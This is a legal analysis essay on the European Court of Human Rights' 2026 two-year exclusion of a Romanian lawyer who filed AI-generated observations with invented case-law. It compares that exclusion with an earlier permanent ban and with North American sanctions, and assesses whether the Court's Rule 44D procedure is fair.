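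Nothing of the lawyer's account has surfaced beyond her admissions and the two short descriptions that the Registry quoted. She may have told the Court about illness, a tight deadline or an assistant who prepared the draft, and she may have apologised. Any such explanation would help outsiders judge whether two years was proportionate. No published copy of the reasoned decision has been found, but the Court served it on her, so she could perhaps explain the reasoning.

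On the day of the announcement, Codruț (2026), in *CEDO anunță că a interzis pentru doi ani un avocat român* on the Romanian news site Stiripesurse, gave a name for the lawyer. The article attributed the name to another outlet, G4 Media, and reported it in the conditional. The Court has not confirmed the name, and a mistaken identification could seriously damage an uninvolved lawyer's career.

The exclusion does not automatically end her right to practise in Romania, as Hodea pointed out. The national and Iași bars both know about the Court's decision, but a few searches of Romanian news found no public statement from either about the exclusion or possible proceedings of their own.

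## How does the two-year bar compare with earlier exclusions in grounds and length?

The European Court of Human Rights excluded one lawyer permanently in 2018 and another for two years in 2026. A limited web search found no other general exclusions, so this comparison covers only two cases. The Court has not publicly explained the length of either exclusion.

| | Nataliya Tselovalnichenko | The Romanian lawyer |
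|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | 4 December 2018 | 13 November 2026 |
| Rule applied | Old Rule 36 § 4 (b) | Rule 44D §§ 1 and 2 |
| Who decided | "The Court", without naming a judge or Chamber | The President of the Court, on a Chamber's proposal |
| Conduct | Documents with signs of forgery, and applications for dead clients | AI-drafted observations with invented and misdescribed case-law |
| Cases with misconduct | "A number" with suspect documents and "several others" for dead clients | One |
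| Clients who lost their lawyer | Nearly 200, according to Pravdoshukach | Not reported |
| Lawyer's response | Evasive or missing replies | Admitted using AI and checking too little, but played down the errors |
| Length | Permanent | Two years |
| Did the Court name the lawyer? | Yes | No |

Published decisions identify at least six of the applications with suspect documents, five of them in *Chepelenko*. In another, the European Court of Human Rights noticed that a letter supposedly issued in January 2017 referred to no legislation later than 2013. Tselovalnichenko replied that the client had lost interest.

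### Fraud and carelessness

In a 2018 press release, reproduced in *Unprecedented lifelong exclusion of a Ukrainian lawyer*, the Court accused Tselovalnichenko of fraud. In 2026 the Registry reported no finding that the Romanian lawyer had tried to deceive anyone. The Court's own words support this difference between the cases more clearly than any other.

The difference would be smaller if Tselovalnichenko had merely forwarded her clients' documents, as she told the Court. On her account, both lawyers filed material that they had neither produced nor checked, because she trusted her clients and the Romanian lawyer trusted software.

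The dates in *Chepelenko* make Tselovalnichenko's conduct look worse than that. By May 2017 she had replied to requests from the European Court of Human Rights for the original letters in at least two of the five cases. She then lodged two more applications, in October and December, each with a letter from an office that had closed years before. The Committee did not comment on this sequence, but by then someone who had merely been inattentive would have had good reason to look more closely. The Registry did not report that anyone had warned the Romanian lawyer before she filed her observations.

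Tselovalnichenko's clients also had more to gain from deceiving the Court. When a Chamber decided in *Volozhanin and Znakovan* whether two detainees had misled it on purpose, it considered whether they stood to benefit. A letter certifying that a Ukrainian public body still owed someone money could help that person win compensation in Strasbourg. An invented judgment might also help win a case, but the judges can look up their own case-law, so carelessness is the more likely explanation for the invented citations in 2026, though this doesn't prove it.

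### Several applications and one set of observations

In 2026 the Chamber found a pattern of errors, but as far as the Registry reported, they were all in one set of observations. A lawyer who files a chatbot's draft without reading it can submit dozens of false references through one bad decision. Tselovalnichenko, by contrast, lodged the five applications in *Chepelenko* separately, between 2 January and 27 December 2017, and had a new chance to examine the evidence each time.

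The number of errors matters even when they are all in one document. More errors mean more work for the Court, and they make it likely that a lawyer who reads even a few of the cited cases will notice that something is wrong.

The Romanian lawyer may also have made similar errors in other cases. The Registry did not say whether she had other cases before the Court or, if she did, whether the Court had checked her observations in them.

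### False facts and false law

The suspect letters could have misled the Court about events in Ukraine. The Court could look up when the offices had closed, but it had no comparable way to find out whether each client was alive.

The Romanian lawyer's errors concerned the Court's own judgments, which the Registry can look up in HUDOC. The errors were therefore less likely than forged evidence to lead to a wrong decision, which is probably the best reason to treat them less severely.

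Even when citations can be checked, checking them can take a lot of work. According to the European Court of Human Rights, a quick search would have revealed many of the errors, but once the Registry's lawyers had found several invented cases, they could no longer trust the other references, including those to real judgments, which might say something different from what the lawyer claimed.

In *Volozhanin and Znakovan*, the Chamber also distinguished simple facts, such as the dates of someone's detention, from matters in dispute. Parties have more latitude on disputed matters, because the Court can reject an argument without treating it as an abuse. That latitude would normally cover a strained reading of a real judgment, but an invented judgment is harder to defend this way, because whether the Court gave a judgment is a simple question of fact, even when a lawyer cites it to argue about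 law.

### What the lawyers told the Court

Tselovalnichenko's replies were evasive, and she did not accept that checking her clients' claims was her job.

The Romanian lawyer played down her errors but admitted that she had not checked enough, and she apparently accepted that she should have.

This difference affects how likely each lawyer was to repeat her conduct. Tselovalnichenko had described forwarding unverified documents as her normal practice, so the Court could expect her to send more. The Romanian lawyer could avoid repeating her errors by looking up each judgment before citing it. Her attempt to play down the errors gave the Court some reason to doubt that she would, but much less reason for doubt than it had in 2018.

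### Why a permanent ban in one case and two years in the other?

The Court gave public reasons for excluding each lawyer, but not for the length of each exclusion. The reasoned decision that the Romanian lawyer received may explain why his or her bar was set at two years, but that decision is not public.

The rest of this comparison is inference. The finding of fraud is the most plausible reason for the permanent ban, because a court that believes a lawyer has deceived it has little reason to trust her again on a fixed date. The number of applications and the evasive replies probably strengthened the case for it. A temporary exclusion makes more sense for carelessness, which the lawyer can correct. This might explain why the Court chose a temporary exclusion in 2026, but not why it chose two years rather than one or three.

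The change in the rules may also explain part of the difference. Unlike Rule 44D, the old Rule 36 § 4 (b) did not mention periods, so the judges may not have thought of a temporary ban in 2018. But since the Court read a permanent ban into that rule, it could presumably have read in a shorter one.

If the President excluded a lawyer today for what Tselovalnichenko did, the exclusion would probably be indefinite, and the lawyer could ask him to lift it, which Tselovalnichenko has no express right to do. Unless the Court has lifted her ban without announcing it, it had lasted eight years by December 2026, four times as long as the Romanian lawyer's two-year exclusion.

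The Court also treated the two lawyers' names differently. In 2018 it wanted Tselovalnichenko's clients to learn of the ban, but in 2026 the Registry withheld the lawyer's name without explaining why. Anonymity spares her some damage to her reputation, but a new client in Iași can't learn from the press release that she is excluded and would have to find out from the bar, the Court or the lawyer herself.

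### The EU Court of Justice's narrower power

There are only two Strasbourg exclusions to compare, so the practice of other courts is also useful. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, can also exclude "an agent, adviser or lawyer from the proceedings" at any time under Article 46 of its Rules of Procedure, which Obreja quotes. It must hear the person concerned and the Advocate General, a member of the court who gives independent opinions on cases, and it must give reasons. Its order takes effect immediately.

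The power in Article 46 resembles removal from a single case in Strasbourg. It is broader in one respect, because it also covers agents, who represent governments and EU institutions, whereas Rule 36 § 4 (c) covers only people who act for applicants. But the passage Obreja quotes does not provide for excluding a lawyer from other cases, so a lawyer who filed invented judgments in Luxembourg could lose the right to act in that case and still appear in the next one. Article 46 therefore offers no guidance on how long a general exclusion should last.

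### Three suspensions in North America

Courts and regulators elsewhere have suspended lawyers for fixed periods over AI-generated citations. Three North American decisions from May to July 2026 give some idea of the range. They are not a representative sample, and they leave out lawyers who were only fined, like the Czech lawyer.

The closest match is *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city over legal fees, and lawyers on both sides cited invented cases. Judge Sharion Aycock barred two of them, Kathleen Wilson and Kathryn Williams, from appearing in any case in that court for two years. She also fined Wilson $2,500 and Williams $3,500, ordered Wilson to take a course on AI and legal ethics, and referred both for professional discipline.

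The two-year period and the limit to one court match the Strasbourg decision, but Aycock found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Williams had ignored her firm's policy of verifying AI output and had used research software that, by her first account, was not designed to cover Mississippi law. Wilson said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. Both had filed more than one document with false or inaccurate references.

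Aycock interpreted "bad faith" broadly in this decision. She considered relying on AI output without verifying it enough on its own to support such a finding, although she also examined each lawyer's circumstances. By that standard, the Romanian lawyer might also have acted in bad faith, even if she believed every citation was real.

Williams also tried to play down her errors by stressing that her statements of the law were correct, even though the cases she had cited for them did not exist. Aycock gave her no credit for this and quoted another judge, who had called the same situation "a stroke of pure luck". The Romanian lawyer could not have used this defence for all her errors, because some of the real judgments she cited plainly contradicted her arguments.

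The two courts treated the lawyers' colleagues differently. Aycock removed two local lawyers from the case and fined them $1,000 each for not checking filings that bore their signatures. This left both sides without a lawyer, so she gave them 60 days to find new ones. In Strasbourg, the second representative remained in the case, and the Registry did not report whether that colleague had signed the observations.

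Aycock wrote that she had to choose the least severe sanction that would deter others, and that a lighter one would not be enough. She did not explain why deterrence required two years rather than one. But her published 23-page order lists the invented cases and describes what each lawyer said, so readers can judge the penalty for themselves.

The Georgia Supreme Court imposed a shorter exclusion in a case where the consequences were arguably worse. It suspended a county prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, from practising before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). Her brief cited nonexistent cases and others that did not match her arguments. The trial court used the brief in refusing a new trial to a woman convicted of murder, and the Supreme Court set that refusal aside. In the appeal, Leslie also cited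 cases that did not support her argument. By contrast, the Registry did not report that any judge had relied on the Romanian lawyer's citations.

In the third decision, a Canadian professional regulator, Ontario's Law Society Tribunal, suspended the Toronto lawyer Mary Hyun-Sook Lee for six months from 17 July and ordered her to pay 10,000 Canadian dollars in costs, according to Law Times' *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license*. She had used ChatGPT to prepare a document for a family case. Three of the four cases cited in it did not exist, and the fourth contradicted her argument, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer 'misled court on AI use'* (2026). She then misled the court and the Law Society of Ontario about how she had prepared the document. The tribunal indicated that it might have been more severe if the case had not already had serious consequences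 for her, according to the Law Gazette.

Lee's six months may be a heavier penalty than the Romanian lawyer's two years, because Lee could not practise law at all. The Romanian lawyer can still advise clients and appear in Romanian courts unless her bar association suspends her. How much a bar from one court affects a lawyer also depends on how often she appears there. Williams told Aycock that she had never had another case in Mississippi, so her two-year bar may hardly affect her. The Romanian lawyer would also lose little if she goes to Strasbourg once a decade, but she could lose most of her practice if she does mainly human rights work. The Registry did not report which is the case.

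### Is two years too long?

A case can be made that two years is too long. By the Registry's account, the Chamber did not find that the lawyer had meant to deceive the Court or had done the same thing in another case. The President of the Chamber could have refused her observations, or removed her from the case if the conditions were met. Either measure would have dealt with the faulty text without depriving any clients she had in other cases of their lawyer. Georgia's highest court imposed only a six-month bar on a prosecutor whose false citations had ended up in a trial court's decision in a murder case.

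The Court's treatment of other lawyers is harder to reconcile with the two-year exclusion. Eight months earlier, in *Volozhanin and Znakovan*, a Chamber had inferred an intention to mislead from false detention dates that two experienced lawyers had submitted. In *Ferrara and Others v. Italy* (2023), three lawyers had multiplied court cases to collect more fees. The Court did not announce an exclusion in either decision. On the public record, a careless lawyer was excluded for two years, while lawyers involved in deliberate abuse received a warning. However, these are only two decisions, and the Court may have acted later without publicising it.

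The Court could answer that it rejected the applications in those two cases, whereas the Romanian lawyer's clients may still get a ruling. Exclusion puts the consequences on the lawyer, who made the mistake. That is fairer to the clients in the case than losing it because of citations they probably never read, especially as they still have another representative. It is less fair to any other clients she had, who must replace her although nobody has found fault with their cases.

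Two years can also reasonably be seen as lenient. Looking up a case before citing it is one of a lawyer's most basic tasks, and for some references she had not done it at all. She cited these judgments to the court that had supposedly given them and, when confronted, still described the result as "citation errors". Yet she keeps her licence, the Registry reported no fine or compulsory course, and the press release does not name her. She can ask the President to restore her rights before the two years are up.

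The exclusion may also need to be long enough to deter other lawyers. Strasbourg cases often take three years or more, so a lawyer excluded for a few months might miss only one or two deadlines, which a colleague could cover. With a text generator, a lawyer can produce in minutes long observations that take the Registry days to check. If the Court did nothing more than ignore false citations, some lawyers might not bother to check their citations.

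The published facts somewhat favor the argument that two years is too long. Deterrence justifies a real penalty, but it does not explain why one year would have been too short for a lawyer with no reported history of misconduct. The full decision could change that assessment, because the Registry's description would fit both ten invented cases filed during a family emergency and a hundred filed after months of preparation.

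## Does the procedure meet the standards the Court sets for States that punish lawyers?

Rule 44D meets several of the standards the Court applies to States, including a chance to comment and a reasoned decision. Its main shortcoming is that an excluded lawyer cannot challenge the decision before anyone else.

### Two Estonian lawyers removed from single cases

In *Angerjärv and Greinoman v. Estonia* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights considered what lawyers can expect when a judge removes them from a case. Judges of the Harju County Court had removed two members of the Estonian bar from civil cases.

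Mart Angerjärv had argued with the judge at a preliminary hearing in May 2017 about which evidence was relevant, and had asked the court to replace her. The president of the county court refused. The next day the judge removed Angerjärv for behaving incompetently, in bad faith and with contempt for the court.

Maksim Greinoman promised to withdraw a claim in writing but did not, despite repeated requests from the judge. He accused her of pressuring his client and tried to have her disciplined and taken off the case. She asked to step down, but the president of the court kept her on. In April 2018 she removed Greinoman for acting irresponsibly and dishonestly.

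Estonian law allowed lawyers to appeal against a fine or detention for misconduct in court, but not against removal. Both men complained to Strasbourg about this, and Greinoman added that he had had no chance to comment beforehand.

The two lawyers lost their case. Article 6 § 1 of the Convention guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, but only for criminal charges and disputes over civil rights and obligations. The Court found that removal was a way of keeping proceedings in order, not a criminal penalty. It accepted that practising law is a civil right, but held that the removals had not decided that right because they were not "a general ban on representing (any) clients before (all or certain) courts". The lawyers could still advise the same clients outside the courtroom and represent other clients. Their complaints under Article 8, which protects private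 life, failed because the lawyers had not shown serious enough consequences.

Three of the seven judges disagreed about Article 6. Frédéric Krenc, joined by Andreas Zünd, pointed out that the Court had applied the article to lawyers who received only a warning from a disciplinary body. He saw no reason why a lawyer whom a judge had removed from a case should have less protection.

### Why a general exclusion is different

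Under the distinction the majority drew in *Angerjärv*, a general exclusion is the kind of measure to which Article 6 applies. The Court contrasted the Estonian removals with *Helmut Blum v. Austria* (2016), in which a lawyer lost the right to represent clients before certain courts for nearly four years during disciplinary proceedings. Article 6 applied to that measure even though it was provisional. In a 1981 case about Belgian doctors, suspensions of between 15 days and three months were enough for Article 6 to apply.

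The two-year exclusion of the Romanian lawyer is closer to the Austrian case than to the Estonian ones, because it covers all her clients before one court. The comparison is not exact, because Article 6 protects rights that domestic law at least arguably recognises, whereas the right to represent applicants in Strasbourg comes from the Court's own Rules. But if a national supreme court barred a lawyer from all its cases for two years, the Court would probably find that Article 6 applied.

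The Court now gives lawyers more protection against removal from a single case than it required Estonia to give, because Rule 36 § 4 (c) lets the representative comment first. Krenc mentioned this change in his dissent. The third dissenter, Georgios Serghides, wrote in a footnote that the amended Rules 36 and 44D were compatible with Article 6 because lawyers could comment before the decision. This supports Rule 44D, but it is one judge's opinion, and he did not discuss who decides on an exclusion or whether anyone can review it.

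### A disbarment without sufficient reasons

The penalty in the second case was much harsher. Yalchin Imanov, a human rights lawyer in Azerbaijan, visited a client in Gobustan Prison on 8 August 2017. The client told him that prison staff had beaten him with batons and tied him to a metal pole for three hours, and Imanov saw injuries on his body. Imanov told journalists the same day and complained to the authorities the next day. The Prison Service then asked the Azerbaijani bar to discipline him for making false and defamatory statements. The bar suspended him and took the matter to court, and in February 2019 a judge ordered his disbarment. Two higher courts upheld the order.

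In *Imanov v. Azerbaijan* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that disbarring a lawyer had violated his freedom of expression and his right to respect for private life. He had spoken about a matter of public interest, and his statements had some factual basis. The Azerbaijani courts had not explained why they chose disbarment, the harshest penalty in the profession, or why his misconduct was serious enough to justify it. The Court awarded him 10,000 euros in damages.

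Much of this reasoning would not help a lawyer who had filed invented citations. Imanov was disbarred for repeating a prisoner's allegations of torture, in a country where the Court had already noted a pattern of arbitrary measures against government critics and human rights defenders. In that context, the Court said that disbarment would need "particularly weighty reasons". A temporary exclusion from one court for careless work would not need the same scrutiny.

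The Court does not always side with lawyers who have lost their licence. *The rights of lawyers in the Court's case-law* (2024), published by the Court's Registry, lists two Lithuanian cases from 2017, *Jankauskas (no. 2)* and *Lekavičienė*, in which the Court found no violation of Article 8. But the principle that whoever punishes a lawyer should explain the choice of penalty also applies outside political cases.

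### The Council of Europe's standards and whom they bind

In *Imanov* the Court also relied on Recommendation R (2000) 21 of the Committee of Ministers, which asks States to keep penalties for lawyers proportionate. Recommendations do not bind States. The Council of Europe (2025) has since drawn up a treaty, the Convention for the Protection of the Profession of Lawyer, which it opened for signature on 13 May 2025. Under Article 8 of this lawyers' convention, States that join must ensure that:

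- the grounds for discipline come from professional standards laid down by law;
- an independent and impartial body hears the case, without undue delay;
- the lawyer has a fair trial and can have a lawyer of their own;
- the lawyer can challenge the outcome before an independent and impartial court;
- penalties are proportionate, and only the most serious breaches lead to a prohibition on practising.

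The treaty defines lawyers' professional activities to include work on cases before international courts, so a State that joins must not harass a lawyer for bringing a case in Strasbourg. But Article 8 imposes its duties on the "Parties", and the Court is not one. States have only begun to ratify the treaty. Bosnia and Herzegovina was the first, according to the Ukrainian National Bar Association's *Convention for the Protection of the Profession of Lawyer*.

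The European Convention on Human Rights does not give an excluded lawyer a claim either. Article 6 requires States to provide a fair hearing, and the Court accepts complaints only against States. When the President and the Chambers exclude someone, they are bound instead by Rule 44D, which the Court's judges wrote and can amend.

The other standards therefore serve only as a benchmark, but a reasonable one, because the Court expects national judges to respect Article 6 and has relied on the 2000 recommendation in a case against a State. Serghides also used Article 6 to assess the Court's own Rules.

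### Could a lawyer foresee the penalty?

In its explanatory report on the lawyers' convention, the Council of Europe (2025) warned against disciplinary proceedings based on general and vague terms. Rule 44D does poorly by this standard because it lists no types of misconduct. The Estonian provision listed dishonesty, incompetence, irresponsibility, obstruction in bad faith and repeated disobedience, but Krenc still thought it very broad.

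The Court could reply that other texts fill the gap. According to the explanatory report, professional standards can come from legislation, regulations or bar association codes. The Chamber relied on such standards in 2026, and any competent lawyer would expect citing non-existent judgments to breach them.

The penalty was harder to foresee. The only known precedent, the permanent ban of 2018, did not concern carelessness. A lawyer reading Rule 44D in early 2026 could not have predicted whether careless citations would lead to a warning, a few months' exclusion or several years'.

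### A chance to answer, but apparently no hearing

Rule 44D does better on the right to be heard. The Romanian lawyer had two opportunities to comment, far more than Greinoman had by his own account. The rule does not mention a right to legal assistance, but it does not prevent a lawyer from getting help with the comments.

The lack of an oral hearing is a bigger problem. Disciplinary bodies do not always need to hold one, but the Council of Europe considers it necessary when the facts are disputed and the lawyer's credibility is at issue, or when the penalty could damage their professional reputation.

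Both considerations applied in 2026. The Chamber did not believe part of the lawyer's account of how far she had checked her citations. The Court mentioned an exchange of comments but no hearing. The judges did not need to hear her to establish that a case was missing from HUDOC, but they might have learned more by questioning her about how she had prepared the observations and whether she had tried to verify any of them.

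### The Chamber proposes and the President decides

In both Estonian cases, the judge who removed the lawyer was the one he had accused of bias. Krenc and Serghides thought this raised reasonable doubts about impartiality. They cited the Grand Chamber's 2005 judgment in *Kyprianou v. Cyprus*, in which the judges a lawyer had treated with contempt tried, convicted and sentenced him themselves.

Rule 44D avoids the most obvious form of this problem because the Chamber proposes an exclusion and the President decides on it. The President can also test the Chamber's written reasons against the lawyer's comments.

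The protection this offers depends on how closely the President reviews the Chamber's proposal. In 2026 he may have examined the file thoroughly before approving the proposal, but the only published reasoning is the Chamber's.

The President is also a colleague of the judges making the proposal and administers the Court. Part of the 2026 case against the lawyer was that she had wasted the Court's time, so an outside observer could fairly ask whether the President was the best person to judge how badly she had harmed it. This does not suggest that the President was biased, and every court that punishes misconduct in its own proceedings faces some version of this problem. States can solve it by letting a separate court review the case in full, which the Council of Europe expressly allows when the first disciplinary body is not independent enough. Rule 44D has no second stage.

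### Reasons and proportionality

In theory, the duty to give reasons is a clear advantage over Imanov's case, in which the judges did not explain why he deserved disbarment.

The 2026 decision may have the same fault, because the public summary does not explain why the bar lasts two years or why a milder measure was not enough. If the full decision also omits these reasons, it falls short of what the Court demanded of Azerbaijan. If it includes them, the lawyer has received proper reasons even though the public has not seen them.

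Rule 44D does not mention proportionality. Its requirement of exceptional circumstances partly serves the same purpose by ruling out exclusion for ordinary mistakes, but the rule gives no guidance on how long an exclusion should last.

The Council of Europe distinguishes between restricting a lawyer's right to practise and prohibiting practice altogether. A restriction requires "repeated, continuous or serious breaches" of professional standards, and a prohibition requires the most serious breaches. A two-year exclusion from one court is better described as a restriction. Dozens of errors in a single document could count as repeated breaches or as one serious breach, so the Romanian lawyer's conduct probably met the standard for a restriction. An indefinite exclusion would need stronger grounds, particularly for a lawyer who works mainly on Strasbourg cases.

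### No appeal

No other international court can review the Strasbourg Court's decision to exclude a lawyer. A national court would very probably refuse to review it, since judges of international courts generally have immunity for their official acts.

Article 6 does not necessarily require an appeal. The dissenting judges in *Angerjärv* acknowledged this, although Krenc considered the lack of any judicial review the most important failing in the Estonian procedure. In his view, the article entitles people to bring a dispute about their civil rights before a court at least once. Whether Rule 44D would satisfy that requirement depends on the President's role when he signs an exclusion. One decision may be enough if he acts as an independent judge who has considered both sides, but if he acts as the Court's chief administrator, no judge has ruled on the dispute. The Court called the 2018 ban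 an internal procedural decision, which suggests an administrative role, but the judges have since added safeguards that make the process look more judicial.

The lawyers' convention is stricter. The Council of Europe considers that when a court restricts a lawyer's right to practise, the lawyer should be able to go to an appellate court. Rule 44D does not meet this standard. In its judgment on the Estonian removals, the Court said that the effect on the lawyer's right to practise matters, not the type of proceedings. This weakens an objection the Court might make, that exclusion, like those removals, is a procedural measure rather than a disciplinary penalty.

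Review can lead to a different result. The disciplinary body of the Estonian bar examined both lawyers' conduct after their removal and did not find an offence by either of them. An appeal court later readmitted Greinoman to the case. Neither outcome proves that the county court judges were wrong, since the disciplinary body was deciding a different question. An appeal also does not guarantee success, and Imanov went through three levels of court before he won in Strasbourg.

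### Can restoration replace an appeal?

An excluded lawyer's closest equivalent to an appeal is a request for restoration under Rule 44D § 3. The rule does not limit the reasons for a request, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion was mistaken or too long.

Restoration is a poor substitute for an appeal, though. The lawyer would be asking the President to admit his own error, and the President may consult the Chamber that proposed the exclusion. A different President might reconsider the case afresh, but Mattias Guyomar's three-year term runs until about May 2028, when the Romanian lawyer's exclusion will have only six months left. Restoration also applies only to the future, so the exclusion stays on the lawyer's record, whereas an appeal court can annul a penalty and declare that the lawyer should never have received it.

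Restoration is a better remedy for lawyers who accept the decision and have changed how they work, and it is essential for anyone excluded indefinitely.

### How much does the gap matter?

The Court has good arguments for keeping the procedure simple. An exclusion covers one court, and the lawyer keeps the licence to practise and can still earn a living at home. If the national bar opens disciplinary proceedings, the lawyer will have the usual safeguards there. Exclusion also protects applicants, who often cannot tell whether their lawyer's work is good. The Tallinn Court of Appeal held in 2013, in a decision cited in *Angerjärv*, that courts must protect people from a plainly incompetent representative even if they chose that person freely.

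An appeal would also take up time that the Court is trying to save. When the Estonian bar asked for a right of appeal in 2017, the Minister of Justice similarly warned of a second dispute running alongside the main case. The argument is less convincing for general exclusions, which already involve separate proceedings with their own comments and decision. The applicants' case does not have to wait for a review of the exclusion.

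The domestic safeguards are also less useful than they seem, because a Romanian disciplinary body could clear the lawyer and she would still be unable to act in Strasbourg. Serghides made the same criticism of the Estonian system, in which the bar could not return a lawyer to the case.

On balance, it is hard to justify having no review of exclusions that last years or have no end date. The Court could provide a review itself, using a panel similar to the one in Rule 44F of its Rules. Under that rule, a committee of three judges from outside the Chamber already handles requests to keep highly sensitive documents secret. The panel would not be fully independent, because its members would still be colleagues of the President, but they would not be ruling on their own decision. Only two general exclusions are publicly known in eight years, so the extra work would probably be small.
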